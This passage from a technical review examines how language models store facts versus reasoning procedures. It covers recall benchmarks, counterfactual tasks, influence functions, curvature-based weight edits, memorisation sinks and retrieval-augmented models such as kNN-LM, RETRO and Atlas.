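
Li then compared how scores on several tests had changed over time among open models of the same size:

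| Test | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (examination questions in many subjects) | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% | 1.99 points |

In a larger regression on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain on obscure facts was 0.13 points a month, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If factual recall per parameter had improved as fast as general benchmark performance is supposed to, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

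This is the best evidence in the group that factual recall and reasoning draw on different resources, because recall did not improve while reasoning improved rapidly. But the developers themselves reported the scores on the other tests, only ten models had a SimpleQA score, and training aimed at exam-style questions could account for some of the gain on GPQA Diamond. GPQA also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge, so it measures much more than reasoning.

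Reasoning before answering did little to help models recall obscure facts. Among 30 pairs of otherwise similar models, the version that reasoned first scored 2.3 points higher on average. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones. *Thinking to Recall* had found that intermediate steps can help a model recall facts it otherwise fails to produce. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts but can't supply facts it never stored.

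What a model stores also depends on how often people write down the particular fact. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Most mentions of a famous bridge omit the year it opened, so fame improves a model's recall of the name much more than its recall of the year.

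Li also used the test to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models, but these estimates have held up poorly. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that, contrary to the paper's description, the first version's code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they corrected both problems, the estimates for the largest closed models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably, and the revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The finding that there was no trend over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made.

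Refusals also make stored knowledge harder to measure. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But at one of the more obscure levels, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%, so the lower score is weak evidence that the newer model had stored less.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Evidence from model size can show that facts need space, but it can't show whether a model solved a given problem or remembered the answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues addressed this question by keeping a task's procedure and changing one of its conventions. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 46 is 81. In base nine, which carries at nine instead of ten, it is 82. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, while a stored table of ordinary sums gives the wrong answer to the second.

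Eleven tasks tested whether a model could work under changed rules. In one, the model had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. In others, it had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a retuned guitar, or draw a house upside down. Each task included a simpler question to check that the model had understood the new rule. In base nine, for example, it had to say which number follows a given one.

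Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from early 2023. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and in some arithmetic settings their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so it usually understood the instructions even when it failed to follow them. Performance could also drop on skills that the new rule did not change. GPT-3.5 wrote valid drawing programs 99% of the time for upright objects, but only 62% to 75% for flipped or rotated ones.

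Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks might just be harder. A person who knows a tune in one key, for example, may have to recall it in that key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step. But difficulty doesn't easily explain which alterations lowered performance most. The models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rare. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on the one that guitarists use most. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic, but a substantial gap remained even with sixteen examples.

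These models were nonetheless doing more than reciting. On most tasks they scored above chance under the new rules, and a model's score under the ordinary rules generally predicted its score under the new ones. Stored answers alone would not produce that relationship. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. The results suggest that this happens when a model learns a procedure but ties it to the conventions most common in its training data.

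### Word problems with new names and numbers

A milder alteration keeps the rules and changes only the details. Mirzadeh and colleagues built *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, into templates and filling in new names and quantities. Two harder versions also add one or two conditions to each problem, according to *Reason from Future* (2025). Accuracy fell for every model tested, all from 2024 or earlier, although the basic version required the same reasoning as the original problems. Many people took this as a sign that the models had memorised the originals, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still describes it that way.

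Later work has weakened that reading. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison on open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using proper significance tests. For five models, the effect disappeared under every prompt format tried. The paper also stresses the need to control for shifts between the original and altered questions, since a template can produce numbers that are harder to work with. A small drop on 100 problems may therefore have nothing to do with memory. The study did not include the largest models or recent ones.

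*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Earlier researchers had found that adding irrelevant sentences greatly reduced accuracy. In this test, such sentences caused a collapse in accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models largely coped with longer or reworded problems.

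Arithmetic no longer seems to be the obstacle. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared a model reasoning in words with the same model writing and running a program for each problem. The program can't miscalculate, yet this method was the least robust to changes in names and numbers. If the model misreads a problem when writing the code, the computer executes the mistake exactly, whereas a model reasoning in words can still recover.

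Tighidet and colleagues report the clearest recent sign of a remaining effect in *MemoReason*, where models did worse when invented details were put into Wikipedia passages. The loss was much smaller than some of those measured in 2023, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. None of these studies has rerun the full set of changed-rule tasks on the strongest models of late 2026.

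### Which training documents matter for an answer

Altered questions show how a model behaves, but not what it learned from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to particular answers, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematics was simple: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or an equation with one unknown.

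Retraining without each document in turn would have been impossible, so they used an influence function, the kind of estimate that Zheng and Jiang had used for text classifiers:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here f(θ) is the log-probability the model gives its written answer, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. Changing the parameters in the direction of the last factor would raise this loss, so the minus sign gives the direction in which training on x pushes them. H describes how sharply the overall loss curves in each direction, which determines how far the parameters would move. The product estimates how much that movement would raise the log-probability of the answer.

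| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer appears there | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The influential documents often contained the answer to factual questions, but for mathematics they tended to contain a method for finding it, such as a short program or formula for the slope of a line. Ruis and colleagues checked whether the 5 million documents lacked worked answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500.

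A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. Control questions with similar wording but no need for reasoning mostly showed no correlation, so the wording is unlikely to be responsible. Relative to the information in the answer, individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

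One result fits less well with reliance on a broad range of sources, which should spread influence across many documents. In the larger model, a greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers came from the top-ranked documents. Ruis and colleagues think this may be noise, and also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to retain it.

The study has other limits. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, so highly influential worked answers could lie outside it. The estimate treats attention as fixed, considers only the feed-forward parts of the network, and ignores the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. Ruis and colleagues did test the method on a smaller scale, by removing the documents it rated most influential from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at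 random. The findings are good evidence about school mathematics that the models could already do reliably, but they may not extend to harder reasoning.

If procedures are what matters, a model might learn some of them from text that contains no facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract, computer-generated data improved later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics.

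### Problems whose answers nobody had written down

A stricter test of recall uses tasks that had no ready-made answer in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small interactive worlds in which the player gets no instructions or stated goal. The player must work out what actions do by trying them, infer what counts as winning and then plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the developers set out to build hundreds of environments that nobody had seen before, so a stored solution would be of no use.

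A high score could still depend heavily on training, even if none of the test environments leaked. Once the format was public, developers could train models on similar games. A model could learn a general routine of trying each action, noting its effect and looking for a goal, then apply that routine to the new test environments.

An open problem in mathematics is a similar test, because there is no published solution for the model to remember. But a new proof can take many of its techniques from the literature, so its correctness doesn't show how much of the method the model recalled.

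The changed-rule tasks and the evidence from training documents show that language models do more than recall finished answers, but the models may still be recalling methods. A model that relied on recalled methods might solve new problems of a familiar kind but struggle where no known method works. This possibility is much harder to test, because an experimenter can change the numbers in a problem or invent a new game but can hardly guarantee that nothing in trillions of training tokens resembles the method for solving it.

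Whether such recall counts as memorisation depends on how widely the method appears. The formula for a slope appears in many documents, and a model trained without any one of them would still learn it from the others, so knowing it is closer to generalisation. A technique that appears in only two or three specialist papers is a rare case in Feldman's sense. To use it, a model must store it, find it in an outside source or work it out again.

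## Where memorised material sits inside a trained network

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model keeps its facts and its methods in the same parameters. To find out, researchers have examined trained networks' parameters and deleted some. A deletion that removes stored material but leaves reasoning intact supports the fourth step of the argument, that storage and reasoning can be separated. Most of this research concerns the feed-forward parts of transformers.

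### A feed-forward layer as keys and values

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear step and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the same calculation as a lookup in a memory. Each row of the first matrix acts as a key, which one unit of the layer compares with the input. The corresponding row of the second matrix is a value, which the unit adds to the output in proportion to how well its key matched. With ReLU units and a threshold bᵢ for each, the output for an input x is

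$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i \max(k_i\cdot x-b_i,\;0)\,v_i$$

where kᵢ is the key of unit i and vᵢ its value.

Two units can store two facts. Suppose the input is three numbers. The first is 1 if the text asks for a capital, the second is 1 if it mentions France, and the third is 1 if it mentions Japan. Otherwise, each is 0. Unit 1 has the key (1, 1, 0), a threshold of 1 and a value that makes "Paris" more probable. Unit 2 has the key (1, 0, 1), the same threshold and a value that makes "Tokyo" more probable.

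| Text | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | favours "Paris" |
| "The capital of Japan is" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | favours "Tokyo" |
| A recipe from France | (0, 1, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 (below threshold) | none |

Deleting unit 1 would erase the fact about France and nothing else. If real networks worked like this, anyone could remove a fact by finding and deleting its unit.

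Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 units in each layer. For 160 of these units, they found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned a topic, such as television programmes.

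Geva and colleagues also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the word that actually followed the key's best-matching training example. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Some units therefore do link a context to its continuation, but few do it as neatly as the units in the toy example. A typical input also activated hundreds of units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output had a different top word from every individual unit.

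Not everything in such a layer is memorisation in the strict sense, and a layer that works by keys and values can still hold mostly general patterns. One of the units, for example, completes "owing in large" with "part", an idiom that a model could learn from many different documents.

In later models, too, a fact usually depends on many units, or neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, usually had to alter many of them to make a model answer a factual question wrongly. Those neurons mostly represented ideas connected with the fact. But one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes "John" more probable in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove one fact could therefore weaken the other.

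### Ranking components by curvature

Merullo and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing neurons by dividing each weight matrix into components that run across many neurons at once. They ranked the components by curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Their edit has four steps:

1. Collect statistics. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each feed-forward weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how much the loss would change if the output changed slightly. Averaging the products of these numbers gives two covariance matrices, A for the activations and G for the gradients.
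2. Approximate the curvature. An exact calculation needs a number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A method called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates them all from A and G, which would have a million entries each.
3. Order the components. The eigenvectors of A are directions vⱼ in the input, each with a strength μⱼ, and those of G are directions uᵢ in the output, each with a strength λᵢ. Every pair of directions defines one component of the matrix, and the curvature along that component is about λᵢμⱼ.
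4. Delete the flat ones. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

In symbols, the third step rewrites the matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}W v_j$$

and the fourth sets Cᵢⱼ to zero wherever λᵢμⱼ is small. The product λᵢμⱼ comes from asking what happens to the loss when W changes by a small amount ε along one component. The loss changes by about ε(g·uᵢ)(a·vⱼ). If the two brackets vary independently, as K-FAC assumes, the average square of this change is ε²λᵢμⱼ. For a model that predicts probabilities, the average squared slope equals the average curvature, provided that the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, as they were here.

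The edit covered three of the model's 32 layers and changed only the two matrices in each that are applied to the layer's input. These matrices hold the keys, which determine what the units respond to. The method doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

Deleting the flattest components can remove memorised material, even though earlier research had found that memorised examples have unusually high curvature. A slight change to the relevant weights can ruin a model's recall of an exact passage, but each memorised example is sensitive to a different change. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and that one shared direction has a curvature of 1 for all of them. Each example also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the others. Averaged over the data,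 the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has a curvature of only 100/1,000, or 0.1, which makes it ten times flatter than the shared one.

Before deleting any components, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised passages and other text activated them. In layer 22, the flattest half of the components were activated 23% more strongly by memorised passages than by other text, while the top tenth were activated 26% more strongly by other text. These are differences of degree, since both kinds of text activated components at both ends of the ranking.

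### What the edit removed

For the main test, Merullo and colleagues collected passages from the training data for which OLMo-2, given the first 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. They also used famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings.

| OLMo-2 7B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
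| Exact recitation of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 |

A rival method, which learns to suppress a given list of passages, cut recitation of similar training passages to 6.0% but left the model reciting 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit worked much better on text it had not been tuned on, which suggests that many memorised passages rely on the same part of the ranking. However, the edit also damaged ordinary prediction, raising perplexity by 20%.

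Curvature may not be essential to the result. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which ranks the parts of a matrix by size and needs no data. At its best settings, this edit left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact, with a perplexity of 22.49. It was practically as good as the curvature-based edit on the 7-billion-parameter model, but left more of the quotations intact on a smaller model.

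The effect on other abilities varied with the kind of task:

| Task | Share of the original score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | true-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without one: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
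| Recitation | 3–16% | training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, gives the most useful comparison because its two versions cover the same subject matter. The edited model lost 13 points on the version where it had to remember the answer and 4 on the version where it could read it, so most of the damage was to recall rather than to understanding the questions.

The ranges come from selected benchmarks, and some results fall outside them. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original score. Accuracy also fell, from 70.8% to 62.4%, on a test that asks whether a walker following directions ends up back at the start, although this task looks more like reasoning than recall.

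Among facts, the edit damaged rare ones most. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by a proxy for frequency taken from a related model, so the ordering is approximate. Still, averaging curvature across training examples should produce this pattern, because a component used for an often-repeated fact matters to many examples and so has higher average curvature.

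In a second experiment, the memorised material was random labels. Merullo and colleagues gave these labels to 10% of the ImageNet images and trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on the dataset. They then edited the model's first and last feed-forward layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images given their random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
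| Noisy training images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on validation images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network had never seen the true labels of the noisy images, so it must have inferred most of them from other images. The gain on validation images shows that storing the noise had somewhat reduced accuracy. A network trained without noise scored 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the noise. In the language model, by contrast, some of the deleted material was useful, and scores fell on the tasks that needed it.

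### A spectrum, with arithmetic near the memory end

Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum, with recitation at one end, logical reasoning at the other, and factual recall and arithmetic in between. Some press coverage described a cleaner division. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, reported "a clear separation" between memory and reasoning, with "pathways" that researchers could remove surgically. Each component is a pattern spread over a whole weight matrix rather than a pathway in any ordinary sense, and the researchers chose the cut-off between those kept and those deleted. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, calls the method "not yet mature" and warns that it can be heavy-handed.

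The result for arithmetic is the most surprising, because adding numbers is a standard example of following a rule. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edited model's score on the mathematics questions of a large examination benchmark fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

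Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised individual sums, much as people learn multiplication tables, a comparison Goodfire also makes. Or it may calculate the answers, using precise components that hardly any other tasks use.

The edit deletes whatever few inputs use, so it can't separate stored answers from a general method of addition that is rarely needed. A method that worked for all numbers would still have low average curvature if sums were rare in the 20 million tokens. Merullo and colleagues cite research that points both ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models add using a form of trigonometry, while Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each cover some cases. Testing the original and edited models on sums that never appeared in the training text would help. If the original model got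 these right and the edited one didn't, the edit must have damaged more than a table of stored answers.

The answer matters for the case for separation because developers could replace a table of memorised sums with a calculator and lose little, but they would want the reasoning network to keep a procedure for calculating. The finding comes from a fairly small model that got a third of these school problems wrong before the edit. Goodfire leaves open where advanced mathematics would fall on the spectrum in a more capable model.

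### Memorised errors built on correct answers

An edit that removes memorised material and spares reasoning doesn't prove that the two were stored separately. *Reason to Rote* finds that small transformers store wrong answers by slightly changing the mechanisms that produce right ones.

In one addition task, 5% of the 40,000 training sums had a false answer that differed from the true one in every digit. The model first learned to add, and gave the correct answers even to these sums. It memorised the false answers only later, and continued to add new numbers correctly.

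The researchers then decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the final output, and checked the first digit of the answer. Partway through the network, the state gave the true digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised false digit for about 10%. By the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model was still computing the right answer, then replacing it with the memorised one in later layers.

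For example, before memorisation, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the true sum is 7564. After the model memorised this false answer, the neuron's activation for that one sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. The researchers call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they put the feed-forward activations from early in training back into the finished model, it largely stopped giving the false answers but could still add.

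The other task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the model has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. When the researchers erased the information about Drew from the model's internal state, the model became substantially worse at recalling memorised false answers, even though it could have attached those answers directly to the wording of the question without identifying Drew. The effect on correct answers was larger.

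In these models, memory depends on reasoning, which works without the memorised errors. This could also explain why deleting the fitted noise in the vision transformer revealed the true label for two-thirds of the images. It would mean that developers can sometimes delete stored material without harming the network's general mechanisms, but can't extract it and expect it to work elsewhere, because it consists of small corrections to those mechanisms.

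How far this applies to facts is uncertain. A false sum is an exception to a rule the model has already learned, whereas no rule predicts the capital of France. The networks were also tiny, with four or eight layers, and were trained from scratch on a single task.

### Building the separation into training

Deleting knowledge from a finished model is also unreliable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. *AI Engram*, however, describes a way to calculate the trace of a chosen memory from a network's existing weights and subtract it, and reports clean results in models with up to billions of parameters.

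Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that ordinary training makes memorised text hard to remove without harming general performance. They trained a model on about 20,000 simple children's stories and repeated 100 others 128 times, so that the model memorised them. In a second version, the repeated text included strings of random tokens. They then identified the neurons responsible and switched them off. Removing the natural stories damaged the model's general performance more than removing the random strings. They reason that a model can predict most of a natural story with its ordinary knowledge of language, so it reuses those mechanisms to memorise the rest. For a simplified linear network, they prove that gradient descent does not reach a solution that fully separates memory from general features.

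Random labels and random strings are a questionable test case for memory in general. They resemble nothing else in the data, which may make them the easiest material to isolate, whereas developers most often need to remove ordinary prose.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to isolate memorisation by assigning neurons in advance, so that repeated stories updated only "memory" neurons and all other text updated only "general" ones. This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned less because they were not trained on the repeated stories, which also contain useful information about language. The general neurons also adapted to the presence of the memory neurons, so switching the memory neurons off made the model worse on new text.

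Memorisation sinks use a looser rule. In the small experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are active for every text, and the other 30% are sinks. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same selection of sinks each time it appears. The shared neurons and the selected sinks both learn from the text, but training on other texts constantly overwrites what the shared neurons have learned about it. The selected sinks are overwritten less, so the text's details build up there. Once the sinks predict the text well, the loss is low, which leaves little training pressure on the shared neurons to store it too.

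After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off all the sinks. An ordinary model that has memorised the repeated stories has a loss close to zero on them. With the sinks off, the loss rose to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. Performance on new stories was about as good as with ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text. So a good deal of the memorised material was still in the shared neurons. The method also depends on identifying repeated texts. It still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well at 50%.

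### A separate switch for each source

The same team went further in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), giving each source of text its own selection of sinks. They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determined a random set of 100 sinks from that pool.

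With 6 million articles each using 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons, every sink serves about 75,000 articles. But any two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average (100 × 100/8,000), so each article's combination is almost unique.

To test removal, the researchers turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the model's probability for the right answer with its average probability for plausible wrong ones. They asked each question with the article's own sinks on, then with the sinks of the most similar other article on instead. As a baseline for complete removal, they also retrained a model without the target articles.

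Switching the sinks had little effect on facts that appeared in several articles. Most facts found in only one article disappeared, and the retrained model could also predict the ones that survived. The switch therefore removed roughly what the model could not have inferred from the rest of the data, which is the definition of memorisation used from the start. Two standard methods of unlearning by further training did much worse, damaging related facts about as fast as the target facts.

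In another test, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model did about as well on questions about the books as a model that had never seen them. When trained further on part of the text, it learned the rest no faster than that model did. When Ghosal and colleagues instead used one of the standard unlearning methods, the same further training brought the knowledge back within ten steps.

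Switching off an article's sinks leaves its information in the weights. Because the title determines which sinks are selected, anyone with the model and the title could switch them on again. The researchers also describe removing an article permanently by setting its sinks' weights to zero. By the same arithmetic, every other article would then lose about 1.25 of its 100 sinks per layer, and the loss would grow with each removal.

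The model showed no measurable loss of general ability. It averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. But these are easy tests of science knowledge and common sense, and on one of them, a choice between two options, both models scored little better than guessing. The benchmarks can't show how well the shared neurons handle reasoning through several steps.

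The method also separates knowledge differently from Karpathy's proposal. It isolates what is unique to one source, so a fact that many articles mention, such as the capital of France, stays in the shared neurons with grammar and inference. A developer who wanted a core with few facts would have to remove widely repeated facts another way.

The right sinks must also be on for the model to use a rare fact. In the Wikipedia tests, the researchers knew which article each question came from, so they could select its sinks directly. A user's question comes without a title, so a working system would first have to find the relevant article among 6 million, as a search engine does.

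## Adding text retrieval to a language model

A developer can keep an ordinary language model and give it a collection of text to search, instead of selecting sinks for each question. Researchers built several such systems between 2019 and 2022. The systems differ mainly in how much of its computation the network can apply to the retrieved text.

### Predicting the next word from similar contexts

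"Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same next words, and a reader can see this without knowing any of the titles. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, proposed that language models are likewise better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. Their k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, therefore looks up what followed similar contexts before. It needs no further training and works in four steps:

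1. Build the store. The trained model runs once over a corpus. At every position, the system saves a key, which is the vector the model computes for the text so far, and a value, which is the token that came next. A corpus of 103 million tokens gives 103 million pairs.
2. Search. For a new text x, the model computes its vector f(x) in the same way, and the system finds the k closest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours.
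3. Turn distances into probabilities. Each neighbour votes for its own next token, and closer neighbours count for more:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}\exp\!\big(-\lVert k_i-f(x)\rVert^2\big)$$

4. Mix the result with the network's own prediction, using a fixed weight λ:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the text is "The old bridge at Arlen opened in", its vector is (1, 2), and the search returns three neighbours:

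| Stored context | Next token | Key | Squared distance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Arlen bridge opened in" | 1932 | (1, 3) | 1 | e⁻¹ = 0.368 |
| "Arlen's bridge, completed in" | 1932 | (2, 3) | 2 | e⁻² = 0.135 |
| "The bridge at Corrie opened in" | 1951 | (2, 1) | 2 | e⁻² = 0.135 |

The votes add up to 0.638, so the neighbours give 1932 a probability of 0.79 and 1951 a probability of 0.21. Suppose the network alone gives 1932 only 0.04 and 1951 0.08. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives 1932, the right year, a probability of 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 0.23, which is now higher than the 0.11 for 1951.

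A bad search does limited harm. If no neighbour has the right token, that token keeps three-quarters of its probability, which raises the loss by 0.4 bits. The successful lookup in the example lowers the loss by 2.5 bits. A few good lookups on rare names and dates can therefore lower perplexity even if most lookups are useless.

On a standard Wikipedia benchmark, retrieving from a store of its own training text lowered a 247-million-parameter model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, so the gain required no new text. The largest improvements were on rare patterns such as names and facts. A store could also replace training on more text. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and training on 3 billion tokens lowered this to 15.17. The model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 when it retrieved from a store of the 3 billion.

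Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether parameters could replace the store. They trained the same network without dropout until it had memorised its training set completely. Mixing that network's predictions with the original's improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. They conjecture that memorising everything in the parameters makes the network's vectors worse at showing which contexts are alike, while a store leaves those vectors unchanged. This result directly supports keeping memory separate, although the memorising network was badly overfitted (validation perplexity 28.59, against 17.96 for the original), and ordinary training stops far short of that.

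Memory also explains only part of the gain. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of it without retrieval, by combining predictions from two of the network's internal representations.

### Passing retrieved text through the network

In a kNN-LM, the neighbours affect only the final probabilities, so the network can't compute anything from them. Later systems feed the retrieved text itself into the network.

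In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a model to fill in missing words using documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The search component learned from the same task, because the training signal passed back through the retrieval step. REALM beat earlier systems by 4 to 16 percentage points on three sets of factual questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the source of the abbreviation RAG, connected a search component to a model already trained to write text. The paper showed that replacing the system's store of documents could update its knowledge.

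RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, searches repeatedly as it writes. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, and its store holds each chunk with the 64 tokens that followed it, because what followed a similar passage is often a good guide to what comes next. After each chunk, RETRO finds similar ones in the store. Some of its layers then use cross-attention (attention directed at a separate text) to draw on the retrieved passages while it writes the next chunk. Searching by chunk also saves space: for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes of vectors, while RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes.

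Atlas, by Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), trains the search component according to how much each passage helps the language model. If the language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with one passage, 0.3 with a second and 0.1 with a third, the search component learns to weight the passages in the ratio 6:3:1.

| System | What it retrieves | How often | Where the result enters | Training of the search |
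|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | next tokens | at every token | final probabilities | none |
| REALM | documents | once per prompt | in front of the prompt | together with the model |
| RAG | passages | once per prompt | cross-attention | adjusted for the task |
| RETRO | chunks and their continuations | every 64 tokens | cross-attention in some layers | none |
| Atlas | 20 passages | once per question | cross-attention | together with the model |

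A network has to learn to use retrieved text. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on 64 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. A model without retrieval answered 6.5% of questions correctly. Adding retrieval only during fine-tuning raised this to 9.0%. A model that was also pretrained with retrieved passages reached 39.9%, even though its search component stayed fixed throughout pretraining.

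### Comparisons with much larger models

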